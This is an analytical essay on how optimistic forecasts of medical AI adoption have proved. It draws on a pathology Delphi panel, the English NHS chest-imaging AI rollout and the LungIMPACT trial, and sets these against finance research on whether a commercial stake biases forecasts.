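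Respondents who rated their knowledge of AI as advanced were much more likely than those with the least knowledge to expect change within five years, and more likely to expect partial replacement. Few of these respondents had a product to sell, so this is some evidence that knowing the technology shortens forecasts even without a strong commercial stake. The evidence is weak, since respondents rated their own knowledge and enthusiasts may have studied AI because they already expected a lot from it.

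The sample has the same weakness as the ESR's. In a companion paper, Huisman and colleagues report response rates of 2.6% in the Italian radiology society, 2.2% in the French one and 13.7% in the Dutch one. They recruited 30% of respondents through social media and personal networks, and closed the survey when they reached their target of 1,000.

### A forecast for pathology in 2030

Pathologists, who diagnose disease by examining tissue, have made a much more detailed forecast. For *Computational pathology in 2030*, Berbís, McClintock and colleagues (2023) questioned 24 experts between December 2020 and March 2021 using the Delphi method, in which panellists answer anonymously, see a summary of the group's answers and can then revise their own. Each expert had published at least one paper on AI in pathology, and nearly all were practising pathologists. They were therefore both builders and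 users of the technology, and had reputations and research funding at stake.

The panel rated how likely various AI tools were to be in routine use in pathology laboratories by 2030, on a scale from "impossible" to "certain". It rated five as certain, including software that finds cancer in lymph nodes and software that counts dividing cells. It rated another 17 as very likely. The experts also thought it very likely that laboratories would hand 15 tasks over completely to AI, including screening cervical samples and checking lymph nodes for cancer. When they made these forecasts, no AI program was in routine use in typical laboratories.

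The panel was confident that AI would be adopted and would improve diagnostic accuracy, but not that it would save money. The experts disagreed on whether AI would lower the cost per case, and most thought it wouldn't within eight to ten years. They expected little change in the total number of pathologists' jobs. Many forecasts of medical AI have not distinguished adoption and accuracy from savings.

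The experts' agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. They reached consensus on 48 of 180 statements in the first round of scoring, and on 141 in total after they saw the group's median answers and scored the remaining statements again. No new evidence about laboratories had appeared in those few weeks, so some of the experts probably just moved towards the median. All 24 also came from the small group of pathologists already working on AI, who may share blind spots.

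Pathology also had to switch to digital images, which AI needs and which radiology had adopted years earlier. Pathologists have traditionally looked at glass slides under a microscope. Tan‐Garcia, Chua and Leow (2025), in *Computational pathology in the age of artificial intelligence*, write that many laboratories around the world now use digital slides routinely. That removes one obstacle to using AI, but it doesn't show how many of these laboratories use it.

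The panel did not define what share of laboratories counts as routine use. If someone settles that first, the forecast's calibration will be unusually easy to check in 2030. If "very likely" means a 90% chance, about 15 of the 17 tools with that rating should be in routine use by then. All five tools rated "certain" should be too, and even one clear miss among them would be strong evidence of overconfidence.

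## Government plans compared with delivery: the English health service

Governments forecast the adoption of medical AI as buyers rather than sellers. In England, most hospitals belong to the tax-funded National Health Service (NHS), and ministers often announce when it will get a new technology. They have a political incentive to promise faster care, because they get credit when they make the promise and may have left the job by the time it is due. They also provide the money, which should make adoption easier for them to predict than for a vendor.

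### The AI Diagnostic Fund

On 23 June 2023, the health secretary, Steve Barclay, announced £21 million for AI that helps doctors to read scans. The UK government's *£21 million to roll out artificial intelligence across the NHS* said that hospitals could bid for the money and use it to treat people more quickly "this winter". A blog post dated the same day, the Department of Health and Social Care's *How we are delivering innovation in health and social care services* (2023), already described AI for diagnosing lung cancer as "being rolled out" across England.

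The money went to 66 of England's 124 acute trusts, which run its general hospitals. They worked in 12 regional imaging networks and bought software for chest X-rays and chest CT scans. NHS England, which ran the programme, expected the networks to sign contracts by November 2023 and the software to be in use in December.

*Procurement and early deployment of artificial intelligence tools for chest diagnostics* (Ramsay, Crellin and colleagues, 2025), a study led from University College London, draws on interviews with 51 people, observations of 57 meetings and other activities, and 166 documents. The three networks studied most closely signed their contracts between four and ten months late. The team's full report, *Implementing artificial intelligence in chest diagnostics for lung disease* (Ramsay, Herbert and colleagues, 2026), dates the first use on patients to April 2024, after the winter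 that Barclay had mentioned. Digital Health's *It's harder than expected to implement AI in the NHS, finds study* (2025) reported that 23 of the 66 trusts were still not using the tools in June 2025, 18 months after the networks should have finished contracting.

The lateness ratios in this table count from the announcement in June 2023.

| Milestone | Planned | Actual | Lateness ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
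| Contracts in the three networks studied closely | November 2023 | March, May and September 2024 | 1.8, 2.2 and 3.0 |
| First trust using the software | December 2023 | April 2024 | 1.7 |
| Half of the 66 trusts using it | December 2023 | Between November 2024 (24 trusts) and June 2025 (43 trusts) | 2.8 to 4.0 |
| All 66 trusts using it | December 2023 | Not by June 2025 | At least 4.0 |

The correct row depends on what NHS England meant. The 2025 article says use should have started in December 2023, which makes the ratio 1.7. The 2026 report says NHS England expected the tools to be in use by that month. That could mean use at all 66 trusts, which would make the ratio at least 4.

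Barclay's press release told the public to expect help that winter, so the date can be judged as a forecast even if NHS England meant it as a target to hurry people along. Ramsay and colleagues found that the tight timetable made it harder to involve the staff whose help the programme needed, so the hurry may have backfired.

### Where the time went

Most of the delay came before anyone used the software on a patient, so it had little to do with how well AI reads X-rays.

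Each network first had to assemble a panel to choose a product, with members who understood chest medicine, hospital computer systems and public purchasing. Long-established networks found these people more easily than new ones. Each network received four to nine bids, and some panel members doubted that they knew enough about AI to tell them apart. The bids came with so much technical paperwork that members risked missing important details, and few took account of the hospitals' computer systems.

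Sixteen companies bid for work in the ten networks studied, and only two won any. Every network then had to deal with queries from losing bidders, including allegations of bias and legal challenges. The networks also had no power to sign contracts for their member trusts. Some asked one trust to sign first and the others to adopt its contract, and in other networks each trust did its own contracting. Ramsay and colleagues estimate that these arrangements added several weeks.

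After that, staff had to connect the software to the systems that store scans and manage radiologists' work. Trusts in the same network often used different systems, so staff had to repeat this at each one. One network used the programme to move its trusts onto a shared system, which delayed this AI product but should make the next one easier to install.

Each trust also had its own approval process and forms for patient safety and data protection, and many would not or could not accept paperwork in another trust's format. Some of the committees met infrequently. Staff then needed training, usually from a few colleagues whom the supplier had taught. NHS England would not release the money until trusts had supplied figures on how their chest imaging worked before AI, which seven networks struggled to produce quickly.

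The programme was meant to relieve overworked staff, but it relied on those same staff to set it up during their busiest season. Interviewees said dedicated project managers made an important difference in the trusts that had them. In other trusts, clinicians did the job on top of their normal work.

A plan with many steps will usually run late even if each step looks manageable. If a trust has an 80% chance of finishing each of six independent steps on time, its chance of finishing all six on time is $0.8^6$, or about 26%. A planner who checks only whether each step is achievable will therefore probably set too early a date.

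The study probably understates the difficulties. Two networks did not take part, one of them because it was having serious trouble with the programme. The June 2025 count of 43 trusts doesn't have this problem, because it covers all 66 trusts.

### Two older forecasts

NHS England could have foreseen most of these problems. Ramsay and colleagues note that the problems match what researchers had already found about other new technology in hospitals. Four years before the fund, the Topol Review, *Preparing the healthcare workforce to deliver the digital future* (2019), had named uneven data, gaps in the rules for handling it and a lack of expertise as major barriers to AI in the NHS. The government had commissioned the review from the American doctor Eric Topol.

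The review also repeated an older forecast. In 2016 another American doctor, Robert Wachter, concluded in a report on NHS computer systems that it was reasonable to expect every trust to reach a high level of digital maturity by 2023. The Topol Review strongly supported "this ambition", treating Wachter's expectation as a goal.

Neither phrase sets a threshold, but the forecast was for every trust, so a few clear exceptions make it wrong. In 2024 Ramsay and colleagues found that many trusts could not automatically link the records they needed to describe their own chest imaging. Two years later the health secretary, James Murray, was still presenting AI for X-rays as part of "shifting the NHS from analogue to digital". Counting to mid-2026, the lateness ratio is at least 1.4. Money may be part of the reason. According to *Digital Maturity Consulting and Strategizing to Optimize Services*,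 less than 1% of the NHS's digital transformation budget for 2020–21 went to building staff's digital skills.

The Topol Review's forecast is a chart of ten technologies, from telemedicine to gene editing, on a timeline from 2020 to 2040. Colours show the proportion of NHS staff each technology is expected to affect, in bands from under 20% to 80% or more. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Dr. Eric Topol*, the chart shows smartphone apps and "reading the genome" (analysing patients' DNA) reaching the top band by 2025, and speech recognition reaching it by 2030.

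The genome entry can be checked against a figure given elsewhere in the review. The NHS hoped to perform up to five million genomic analyses over five years, or a million a year, while England takes more than seven million chest X-rays a year. Even if the NHS met its goal in full, it would have analysed patients' DNA about a seventh as often as it X-rayed their chests, so four fifths of its staff cannot have been working with the results. The forecast is right only if "affected" includes staff who have only had some training in genomics.

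Smartphone apps are harder to score. The NHS App, which lets patients book appointments and order repeat prescriptions, was just becoming available when the review appeared. The 80% figure may be about right if an app counts as affecting a receptionist whenever a patient books through it, but it is probably much too high if the app has to change how a nurse or doctor treats people. The chart's legend doesn't show which meaning was intended, because the colours show how much the experts thought each technology would change care, and the share of staff is only inferred from them.

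The speech recognition forecast runs to 2030, but checking it will raise the same problem of definition. The review also expected telemedicine to be in routine use within a decade but did not define "routine". Its forecast that 90% of NHS jobs would need "some element of digital skills" within 20 years was so broad that it was probably close to true already.

The share of all staff is also a poor measure of AI that reads scans, because radiology departments employ only a small part of the workforce. Most British radiology departments now use AI, but the share could stay in the chart's lowest band even if AI changed every radiologist's job.

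The forecasts came with caveats. The review called its chart a "broad outline", and Health Education England's *Topol Review FAQs* (2019) described the accompanying productivity figures as "first-order approximations" that drew partly on expert opinion. Health Education England, which trained NHS staff and ran the review's secretariat, had a stake in the forecasts, since predicting that new technology would soon affect most staff strengthened the case for spending more on training. But the forecasts that can be checked were wrong because they assumed that most hospitals would soon be using technology that already existed, a mistake that people without such a stake also make.

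### Faster reports without faster diagnosis

The Topol Review also forecast the effect of automated reading of scans, which it said "will lead to faster diagnosis". Patients with possible lung cancer often have a chest X-ray first, then a CT scan if the X-ray looks suspicious, then a specialist appointment and further tests. If software moves suspicious X-rays to the front of the queue, the later steps should start sooner.

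*AI-based chest X-ray prioritization in the lung cancer diagnostic pathway* (Woznitza, Smith and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomised trial called LungIMPACT. It covered 93,326 chest X-rays that family doctors had requested at five English trusts between July 2023 and December 2024. On randomly chosen days, AI software alerted radiology staff to X-rays it classed as abnormal so that they could report those first. Staff could see the software's marks on the images every day, so the trial tested only the effect of changing the reporting order.

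| Median time from X-ray | AI set the priority | AI did not |
|---|---|---|
| To the X-ray report | 34 hours | 47 hours |
| To a CT scan | 53 days | 53 days |
| To a CT scan, counting only scans within 14 days | 8 days | 8 days |
| To a lung cancer diagnosis (558 patients) | 44 days | 46 days |
| To the start of treatment | 76 days | 73 days |

Only the first difference was larger than chance could easily produce. The stage of the cancers at diagnosis didn't differ either.

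Reports came about 13 hours sooner, but a diagnosis took about 46 days. If the whole saving had carried through, the typical patient would have been diagnosed about half a day earlier, an improvement of roughly 1%. The researchers had designed the trial to detect an improvement of ten days. The result therefore shows only that any benefit to patients was too small to detect, and some or all of the 13 hours may still have carried through.

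Almost all the waiting happens at steps other than reporting. Nick Woznitza, who led the trial, said in a statement from UCLH (2026), the London hospital trust where he works: "The bottleneck isn't the reporting; it's everything that happens next." Across England in April 2025, the median wait was two days for a report on an X-ray requested by a family doctor and 15 days for a chest CT scan. If the report arrives half a day earlier, the patient can join the queue for a scan that much sooner, but the hospital has no more scanners or appointments than before.

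Under NHS guidance, a patient with a suspicious X-ray should have a CT scan within 72 hours, preferably on the same day. In the whole trial, only 477 CT scans took place within 72 hours of the X-ray and 172 on the same day, divided almost evenly between the two groups.

Reporting X-rays faster can help if it is fast enough to change the next step. In an earlier and much smaller trial, *Impact of radiographer immediate reporting of X-rays of the chest* (Woznitza, Ghimire and colleagues, 2022), radiographers reported X-rays immediately and sent patients with suspicious ones for a CT scan the same day. The median time to a lung cancer diagnosis fell from 63 days to 32. The trial included only 49 cancers, so the true reduction could be quite different. Still, it makes sense that a report within minutes can help in a way that one after 34 hours can't, because by then the patient has gone home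 and someone has to contact them and find an appointment.

Staff in both groups of LungIMPACT had AI's help, so the trial doesn't show that AI is useless for chest X-rays. In 53 of the 558 cancers, the software marked the X-ray as abnormal but the report called it normal. Those patients waited a median of 106 days for a diagnosis, compared with 38 days when both found something abnormal. Some might have been diagnosed earlier if staff had trusted the software. But staff can't follow every mark it makes. The software and the report disagreed on about 30% of all X-rays, and when experts reviewed 26,505 of these cases, they found nothing that needed action in 21,511.

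The result matters for the AI Diagnostic Fund because eight of the ten networks that Ramsay and colleagues studied had chosen software partly to put urgent scans first. Woznitza and colleagues now advise against using AI for this purpose on X-rays requested by family doctors. The government went ahead with the fund before this evidence was available. The National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises the NHS on what is worth using, had found too little evidence to recommend any AI product for chest X-rays and had named LungIMPACT as the only study that might provide enough.

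### The next deadline: 2029

On 11 June 2026, less than three months after the trial's results appeared, the government announced another £20 million to put AI for chest X-rays in every English trust by 2029 (Digital Health's *Govt pledges £20m to roll out AI X-ray tools across NHS* (2026)). The UK government's *AI to speed up cancer diagnosis for millions of NHS patients* says that half of trusts already have it. The 66 trusts in the original programme are 53% of acute trusts, so the government's figure may mean that nearly all of those 66 now use the software, or only that they have access to it.

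The new date is much more realistic than the old one. The first programme took about ten months to get its first trust started, then added roughly three a month until June 2025. At that pace, the other 58 acute trusts would be using the software by about November 2028. The government has allowed at least two and a half years, compared with six months in 2023. The new trusts can also reuse the first group's documents and contracts. But trusts had to bid for the first round of money, so those still without the software may be less keen or less prepared.

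The accompanying forecast of effects is weaker. The UK government says that, in early data, radiologists analysed scans in an average of four days, compared with eight days previously for the most complex cases. Ian Murray, the minister for digital government, said this meant "a much quicker path to treatment or reassurance". The claim about reassurance is fair, since patients who are well find out sooner. LungIMPACT tested the claim about quicker treatment. Four days is a bigger saving than 13 hours and could matter more, but these patients will wait for the same CT scanners.

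The comparison of four days with eight is also a poor guide to what AI achieved. Ramsay and colleagues warn against simple before-and-after figures because some networks reorganised their reporting at the same time, and some of those changes were affecting backlogs and waiting times before the AI was in use. The claim that more than four million patients have had a faster diagnosis or all-clear has a similar problem. Digital Health described the same four million as patients whose assessment the tools had supported, which counts how many patients the tools were used for and doesn't show that anyone's result came sooner.

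Cancer Research UK's chief executive, Michelle Mitchell, welcomed the money but said AI could speed up diagnosis only with enough staff, capacity and well-designed pathways. The government expects the tools to help more patients start treatment within 62 days of a family doctor's referral. The NHS already has a waiting-time standard for this, so the forecast can be checked, but the national figure could change for many other reasons. The second phase of the evaluation should provide better evidence. Its protocol, *Implementation, Experiences, Impact, and Costs of Artificial Intelligence in Chest Diagnostics*, covers the tools' effects and costs and the experiences of patients and staff.

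## How large the optimism is and how much commercial interest explains

The table compares the medical AI forecasts that have a measurable outcome. L marks a lateness ratio and O an overshoot ratio, and the two shouldn't be averaged together.

| Forecast | Stake | Horizon | Claim | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016: AI better than radiologists | Reputation | 5 years, perhaps 10 | Capability | L 0.2 for single findings; 1.7–4.4 for the whole task, by his own later forecast |
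| IBM, 2017: advice on 12 cancers | Sales | 4 months | Capability | L 1–2.8 |
| IBM, 2015: wider use of Watson for Genomics at 14 centres | Sales | 7 months | Deployment | L at least 5 |
| IBM and the VA, 2016: 10,000 veterans | Sales, public credit | 2 years | Deployment | O 3.7 |
| IBM, 2017: 20,000 patients reached | Sales | 6 months | Deployment | O 0.5 |
| The same, counting only changed treatments | Sales | 6 months | Effect | O 5–24 |
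| Frost & Sullivan, 2016: healthcare AI sales | Report sales | 2 years | Deployment | O at most 3.2 |
| Signify, 2017: imaging software sales | Report sales | 4 years | Deployment | O 1.2–1.5 |
| Signify, 2018 | Report sales | 5 years | Deployment | O 2.8–3.1 |
| Signify, 2020 | Report sales | 4 years | Deployment | O 2.0 |
| Signify, 2021–2024 | Report sales | 4 years | Deployment | O 1.3–1.4 (projected) |
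| Radiology managers, 2017: own plans | Own budget | 2 years | Deployment | O about 1.5 |
| European radiologists, 2018: own plans | Own work | No date | Deployment | O 1.06–1.3 |
| US hospitals, 2024: own plans | Own budget | 1 year | Deployment | O 0.92 |
| Wachter, 2016: every NHS trust digitally mature | Reputation | 7 years | Deployment | L at least 1.4 |
| UK government, 2023: chest AI in use | Political credit | 6 months | Deployment | L 1.7 for the first trust, at least 4 for all |
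| European radiologists, 2018: less reporting work | Own work | 5–10 years | Effect | O 1.7 |

Capability forecasts range from 0.2 to 4.4. Both extremes come from one sentence by Hinton, so the range mostly reflects how vague that sentence was.

For deployment, lateness ratios run from 1.4 to at least 5 and overshoot ratios from 0.5 to 3.7. Hospitals and doctors forecasting their own use of AI were the most accurate, with overshoot ratios of 0.9 to 1.5. Analysts forecasting other people's purchases were usually further off, and the longest delays were in plans that needed many separate institutions to act.

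Forecast effects were 1.7 to 24 times as large as the measured effects. That range leaves out some of the worst cases, because the ratio can't be calculated when the actual effect is too small to detect, as with the faster cancer diagnosis hoped for in LungIMPACT.

Selection probably makes the upper ends too high, since IBM's and Hinton's forecasts became famous because they failed. For example, if the typical forecast takes 1.5 times as long as promised to come true, about two thirds take between 0.9 and 2.5 times as long, and people remember only the fifth with the largest proportional delays, then the typical remembered forecast takes about 2.8 times as long as promised. Selection affects Signify's forecasts less because they form a nearly complete series, but they come from one firm and overlap heavily.

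Other selection effects make the optimism look smaller than it is. Each "at least" figure in the table will grow until the forecast event happens. Vendors also drop some products without publishing a number to check, and those forecasts were probably among the worst.

The table gives little evidence that commercial interest determines who is too optimistic. IBM had the most to gain, and its deployment ratios range from 0.5 to at least 5. The ratios for forecasters with no product to sell range from 0.9 to at least 4. But this comparison is a poor test, because IBM and the British government were forecasting different things. A good test would compare forecasts of the same thing by people with different stakes, and the nearest examples come from finance.

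### Optimism in people with nothing to sell

The planning fallacy is the tendency to confidently expect one's own project to go to plan while knowing that most similar projects ran late. In *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, Buehler, Griffin and Ross (1994) asked 37 Canadian students who were close to finishing a thesis when they would hand it in. The average forecast was 33.9 days and the average time was 55.5, a lateness ratio of 1.6. The true ratio is higher, because these averages leave out four students who still hadn't finished two semesters later. Fewer than a third of the students met their own date, and fewer than half finished by the date they gave when assuming that everything would go as badly as possible.

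The error was similar for smaller tasks. In a second study, 104 students named a piece of coursework and a private task, such as fixing a bicycle, that they meant to finish within a week. Both kinds took about 1.8 times as long as forecast. The students were on average 74% sure of their coursework dates but met only 37% of them. Students who were told that the researchers would check the accuracy of their forecasts were just as optimistic as the rest, so a wish to impress the researchers probably doesn't explain the error. In two further studies, where students had a deadline in mind as they made their forecasts, tasks took only about 1.2 times as long as forecast.

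One of those studies asked students to think aloud while they forecast. About 71% of their remarks described how the work would go, 3% mentioned possible obstacles and 1% mentioned past problems. Students also blamed temporary circumstances more for their own past delays than for a friend's. Someone who explains each delay that way has little reason to expect another on the next project.

In the last of these studies, Buehler and colleagues also tested a remedy. They gave 123 students a computer exercise and split them into three groups. The first group forecast when they would finish, and their forecasts were 1.3 days too early on average. The second group first recalled how close to the deadline they usually finished, which barely helped. The third group also described how they might end up finishing the new exercise at their usual time, and their bias almost vanished. But their individual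 forecasts were no more accurate. They still missed by 1.9 days on average, compared with 1.8 days in the first group, because they were now too late about as often as too early.

The economic geographer Bent Flyvbjerg turned the idea into reference class forecasting, a procedure for large public works. The planner picks a set of comparable finished projects, finds out how far their costs or dates overran, and adjusts the new forecast to match. In *From Nobel Prize to Project Management*, Flyvbjerg reports that the American Planning Association endorsed the method in April 2005. He blames bad forecasts on both honest optimism and "strategic misrepresentation", in which promoters skew the numbers to win approval. He says the method bypasses both because it bases the forecast on the outcomes of other projects instead of the promoter's judgement. In *Curbing cost overruns in infrastructure*,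 Park (2021) found notable improvements in British cost estimates and attributes them to the method.

The weakness is that a motivated forecaster can choose a flattering comparison. A company selling software that reads chest scans could point to AI note-writing tools, which most American hospitals adopted within about two years. A hospital could answer with the English chest AI programme, which is the better match because it involved the same kind of product and the same approval steps.

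### What a stake adds

A special purpose acquisition company (SPAC) is a shell company that raises money on the stock market and then merges with a private business to take it public. Until recently, American law seemed to protect businesses that listed this way from many lawsuits over their forecasts. Businesses that listed in the ordinary way had no such protection and rarely published forecasts.

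Blankespoor, Hendricks and colleagues (2022), in *A Hard Look at SPAC Projections*, examined SPAC mergers over about twenty years. Four fifths of the mergers came with financial projections, which extended nearly four years ahead on average. The companies met 35% of the revenue forecasts that had come due. SPAC companies projected average revenue growth of 116% a year, while companies that had recently listed in the ordinary way grew 41% a year and similar public companies grew 36%. A company that projects 116% annual growth for two years and achieves 41% has an overshoot ratio of 2.3.

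Sponsors, the people who set up the shell, have a clear incentive to publish high projections because they earn most of their pay only if the merger goes through. In the year after the merger, only 38% of the companies issued any forecast, and those forecasts extended about seven months ahead on average. This suggests that the long projections were made to sell the deal.

The study doesn't isolate the effect of commercial interest, though. It compares some companies' forecasts with other companies' results, so the gap also includes ordinary optimism. Companies that choose this route may also be unusually optimistic.

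Dambra, Even-Tov and Munevar (2023), in *Are SPAC Revenue Forecasts Informative?*, found that optimism was very uneven. On their measure of bias, where positive scores mean the forecast was too high, the average was 1.19 but the median was only 0.05. Most of the excess came from the quarter of companies that forecast the fastest growth, which averaged 3.87, compared with 0.26 for the quarter that forecast the slowest. The fast-growth companies were about eight years old and had average revenue of $5 million before the merger, while the slow-growth companies were about 26 years old and had $670 million. Sponsors in both groups wanted their deals to go through, so that interest alone can't explain the difference. A young company has little history to restrain its forecast, and most medical AI vendors are closer to the fast-growth group.

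Stock analysts provide a better comparison. The investment bank that manages a company's stock market listing, its underwriter, wants the shares to do well and hopes to win the company's next deal. Michaely and Womack (1999), in *Conflict of Interest and the Credibility of Underwriter Analyst Recommendations*, studied 391 companies that listed in the United States in 1990 and 1991. Within a year of listing, analysts at the companies' underwriters issued 112 "buy" recommendations and analysts at other firms issued 102. The returns below are relative to shares of similar-sized companies.

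| Average return on recommended shares | Underwriter's analysts | Other analysts |
|---|---|---|
| 30 trading days before the recommendation | −1.6% | +4.1% |
| 3 days around it | +2.7% | +4.4% |
| 12 months from it | −5.3% | +13.1% |

The underwriters' analysts tended to recommend shares that had been falling, which is consistent with trying to prop up the price. Investors reacted less to their advice than to other analysts', but still too strongly, since the shares did much worse over the following year. The most convincing evidence is that at 12 of the 14 largest underwriters, recommendations of other banks' clients did better than recommendations of the bank's own. This shows that the banks could judge companies well but did so less well when they had a stake.

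Even this doesn't prove that the analysts were insincere. Michaely and Womack note that a company may hire whichever bank thinks most highly of it, and that analysts may grow attached to a company they helped bring to market. The comparison group also had a stake. Agrawal and Chen (2008) point out in *Do Analysts' Conflicts Matter?* that a bank may want future business from companies that aren't yet its clients, so the gap may be smaller than it would be in a comparison with analysts who had no stake.

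A stake in the outcome can push company managers' forecasts in either direction. *Credibility of Management Forecasts* (Rogers and Stocken, 2002) studied 955 forecasts of annual profit by 600 American companies between 1996 and 2000. It estimated how hard it was for outsiders to catch a misleading forecast, using measures such as how much analysts disagreed about the company. Where misleading forecasts were hard to catch, managers of companies in financial trouble were more optimistic than managers of healthy ones. Managers in industries dominated by a few firms were more pessimistic, perhaps because gloomy forecasts discourage new competitors.

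Rogers and Stocken also cite research that found no bias in managers' forecasts when companies were raising money and the threat of lawsuits was severe. SPAC companies were also raising money, but they believed the law protected their forecasts, and their forecasts were far too high. The companies and decades differ, but the contrast suggests that commercial interest biases forecasts most when forecasters face little penalty for being wrong. American regulators seem to have drawn a similar conclusion. According to CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Pros and Cons of IPOs and SPAC Mergers* (2026), January 2024 rules increased the legal risk of making SPAC projections.

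### Turning a vendor's date into a range

None of these studies measured how late vendors' dates are, but they suggest how to correct one. Let $F$ be the time the vendor forecasts and $T$ the time the event actually takes. Then

$$\log\frac{T}{F} = g + s + e$$

where $g$ is the optimism that people show without any stake, $s$ is the extra that comes from the stake, and $e$ is noise that averages zero. Logarithms suit the problem because delays multiply. Taking twice as long and taking half as long are equal errors in opposite directions on this scale.

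Suppose a vendor says that half of a country's hospitals will use its product in two years. The example needs three assumptions:

- Ordinary optimism multiplies the time by 1.6, as it did for the thesis students.
- The stake multiplies it by a further 1.25. This figure is a guess, chosen so that the total is 2, which is within the range of the medical cases.
- The noise has a standard deviation of 0.5 on the log scale, so about two thirds of outcomes fall within a factor of 1.65 of the middle estimate in either direction.

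The middle estimate is then $2 \times 1.6 \times 1.25 = 4$ years. The table shows how the estimate changes with each correction.

| Corrections applied | Middle estimate | 80% range | Chance within 2 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None, only noise | 2.0 years | 1.1–3.8 | 50% |
| Ordinary optimism | 3.2 years | 1.7–6.1 | 17% |
| Ordinary optimism and a known stake effect | 4.0 years | 2.1–7.6 | 8% |
| The same, with the stake effect uncertain | 4.0 years | 1.9–8.4 | 12% |

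The last row assumes that the stake effect varies between vendors with a standard deviation of 0.3. With these numbers, the stake accounts for about a third of the average error on the log scale, and ordinary optimism for the rest. That split is uncertain. If ordinary optimism multiplied the time by only 1.2, as it did for students with a deadline in mind, a total factor of 2 would leave a factor of 1.7 unexplained. Some of that would still not be due to the vendor's stake, because a hospital rollout depends on dozens of people, unlike a thesis, which depends mainly on its author.

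Correcting a vendor's date requires only the total optimism, but correcting a forecast from someone who sells nothing, such as an academic, also requires an estimate of how much of that optimism comes from commercial interest. Under these assumptions, "two years" becomes 3.2 years when an academic says it and 4 when a vendor does. That difference is small compared with the range, which runs from about two years to eight.

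The correction also depends on what the forecast is about. American hospitals slightly underestimated their own AI use a year ahead, so doubling their timelines would have made the forecasts worse. The multiplier should come from past forecasts of similar events, especially events that needed the same people to act.

### When a bias can be subtracted

A manager whose profit forecasts are always three cents a share too low is less accurate than one whose forecasts are one cent too high half the time and one cent too low the other half. But the first manager's forecasts are more useful, because anyone who knows the habit can add three cents and get the exact answer. Hilary, Hsu and Wang (2014) use this example in *Management Forecast Consistency* and test the idea on 6,813 quarterly forecasts by American chief executives. Share prices and analysts' estimates responded more to forecasts from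 executives whose past errors had been consistent, and consistency had two to five times as large an effect as accuracy. Professional investors and experienced analysts were better at making the adjustment than small investors and newer analysts.

A vendor that always forecasts half the true time is like the first manager, and doubling its forecasts corrects them. But this works only if the vendor doesn't change how it forecasts once customers start doubling. A vendor that notices may start saying one year instead of two.

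*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models this problem with a well-informed sender who gives a message to a receiver, who then makes a decision that affects them both. The sender can say anything without penalty. If the two want different decisions, the sender reveals only a rough range that contains the truth. Columbia University lecture slides on the model use a simple version in which all true values are equally likely and each side's loss is the square of the gap between the decision made and the one it wanted.

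Suppose a product will take between zero and ten years to reach routine use, and the vendor knows exactly how long. A hospital wants to plan for the true date, but the vendor wants it to plan for one year earlier so that it buys sooner. If the hospital took the vendor at its word, a vendor who knew the answer was eight years would say seven. Once the hospital learned to add a year, the vendor would say six, so no exact date can stay believable.

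In this example, the vendor can credibly convey only whether the time is under or over seven years. If it says "under seven", the hospital plans for the middle of that range, 3.5 years, and if it says "over seven", the hospital plans for 8.5. When the true time is exactly seven years, the vendor wants the hospital to plan for six, which is equally far from both plans, so it has no reason to prefer either message. It prefers to say "under seven" when the true time is shorter and "over seven" when it is longer, so both messages are honest. If the vendor wanted the hospital to plan two and a half or more years too early, it could not credibly convey anything.

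The hospital in this example loses most of the information even though it knows exactly what the vendor wants. A predictable motive is harder to correct for than a predictable error, because someone with a motive can choose their words with the correction in mind.

The result depends on forecasters facing no penalty for distorting what they say. Rogers and Stocken describe a model by Fischer and Verrecchia in which managers are penalized for distorting their reports. If investors know the managers' incentives, they correct the distortion perfectly and lose no information. If they are unsure of the incentives, they can't tell how much to correct, so they give every report less weight and lose some of the information. Vendors probably fall somewhere between these models. A vendor can lose money by missing a delivery date in a contract with penalties, but it risks little by missing one announced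 at a conference.

### Whether a stake also brings knowledge

People with a commercial stake often know more than outsiders. An underwriter examines a company closely before taking it public, and a vendor knows which hospitals have signed contracts. If that knowledge improved their forecasts more than bias worsened them, discounting those forecasts would be a mistake.

Some finance research supports this. *Conflict or Credibility* argues that favourable research by analysts with a conflict of interest was a believable way to pass on good inside information that the law discouraged them from stating openly. In *Are Analysts Really Too Optimistic?*, Michel and Pandes (2012) found that companies whose analysts tended to forecast higher than their peers later performed better. Earnings forecasts for those companies were also 30% more accurate than for companies whose analysts tended to forecast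 lower than their peers, so an unusually high forecast may reflect skill.

Michaely and Womack tested whether underwriters' knowledge outweighed their bias and found evidence that it did not. Investors reacted less strongly to underwriters' advice than to other brokers' advice, and the shares underwriters recommended did worse. The study covered only one kind of advice in one two-year period.

Insiders also know more about some subjects than others. *Do Managers Always Know Better?* (Hutton, Lee and Shu, 2012) found that managers forecast their company's profits better than analysts when the result depended on the managers' own actions, but worse when it depended on the wider economy. IBM's mixed record on its Watson targets fits this pattern. A vendor's forecast of when it will release a product therefore deserves more trust than its forecast of when hospitals will adopt it.

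A biased forecast can still contain a good deal of information. The thesis students were far too optimistic, but those who forecast longer times generally took longer, and the correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.77. Similarly, if one vendor forecasts two years and another forecasts five, the second product will probably take longer, even if both forecasts are too short.

Hospitals can also ask vendors for their private knowledge in a form that is hard to fake, such as the number of hospitals that use a product every day, with names the buyer can call. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* contrasts models in which people can lie without penalty with models in which they can withhold facts but cannot lie. Asking for checkable numbers comes close to the second situation, so a vendor who has them and won't share them gives the buyer a reason for doubt.

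### Checking records before guessing at motives

We can't tell from a forecaster's interests how large their bias is, or always which direction it runs, as the pessimistic managers in concentrated industries show. People may still explain forecasts by interests because interests are easy to see, while past forecasts take work to collect. Sceptics have interests too. A radiologist, for example, may prefer to believe that software can't replace radiologists, so judging forecasts by motive alone lets people dismiss whichever side they dislike.

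Guessing at motives can also lead to counting the same bias twice. If the multiplier of 2 comes from vendors' past forecasts, it already includes the effect of their commercial stake, so it would be a mistake to add a further penalty because the forecaster is a vendor.

A forecaster's track record can replace much of the guesswork. Suppose the vendor who says "two years" has made three earlier forecasts about separate products, and the events took 1.2 times as long as forecast on average. Under the assumptions in the last row of the table above, this record should get about as much weight as the general figure for vendors. The middle estimate then falls from 4 years to 3.1, and the chance of success within two years rises from 12% to 21%. That change is about as large as the whole effect assumed for the vendor's commercial stake.

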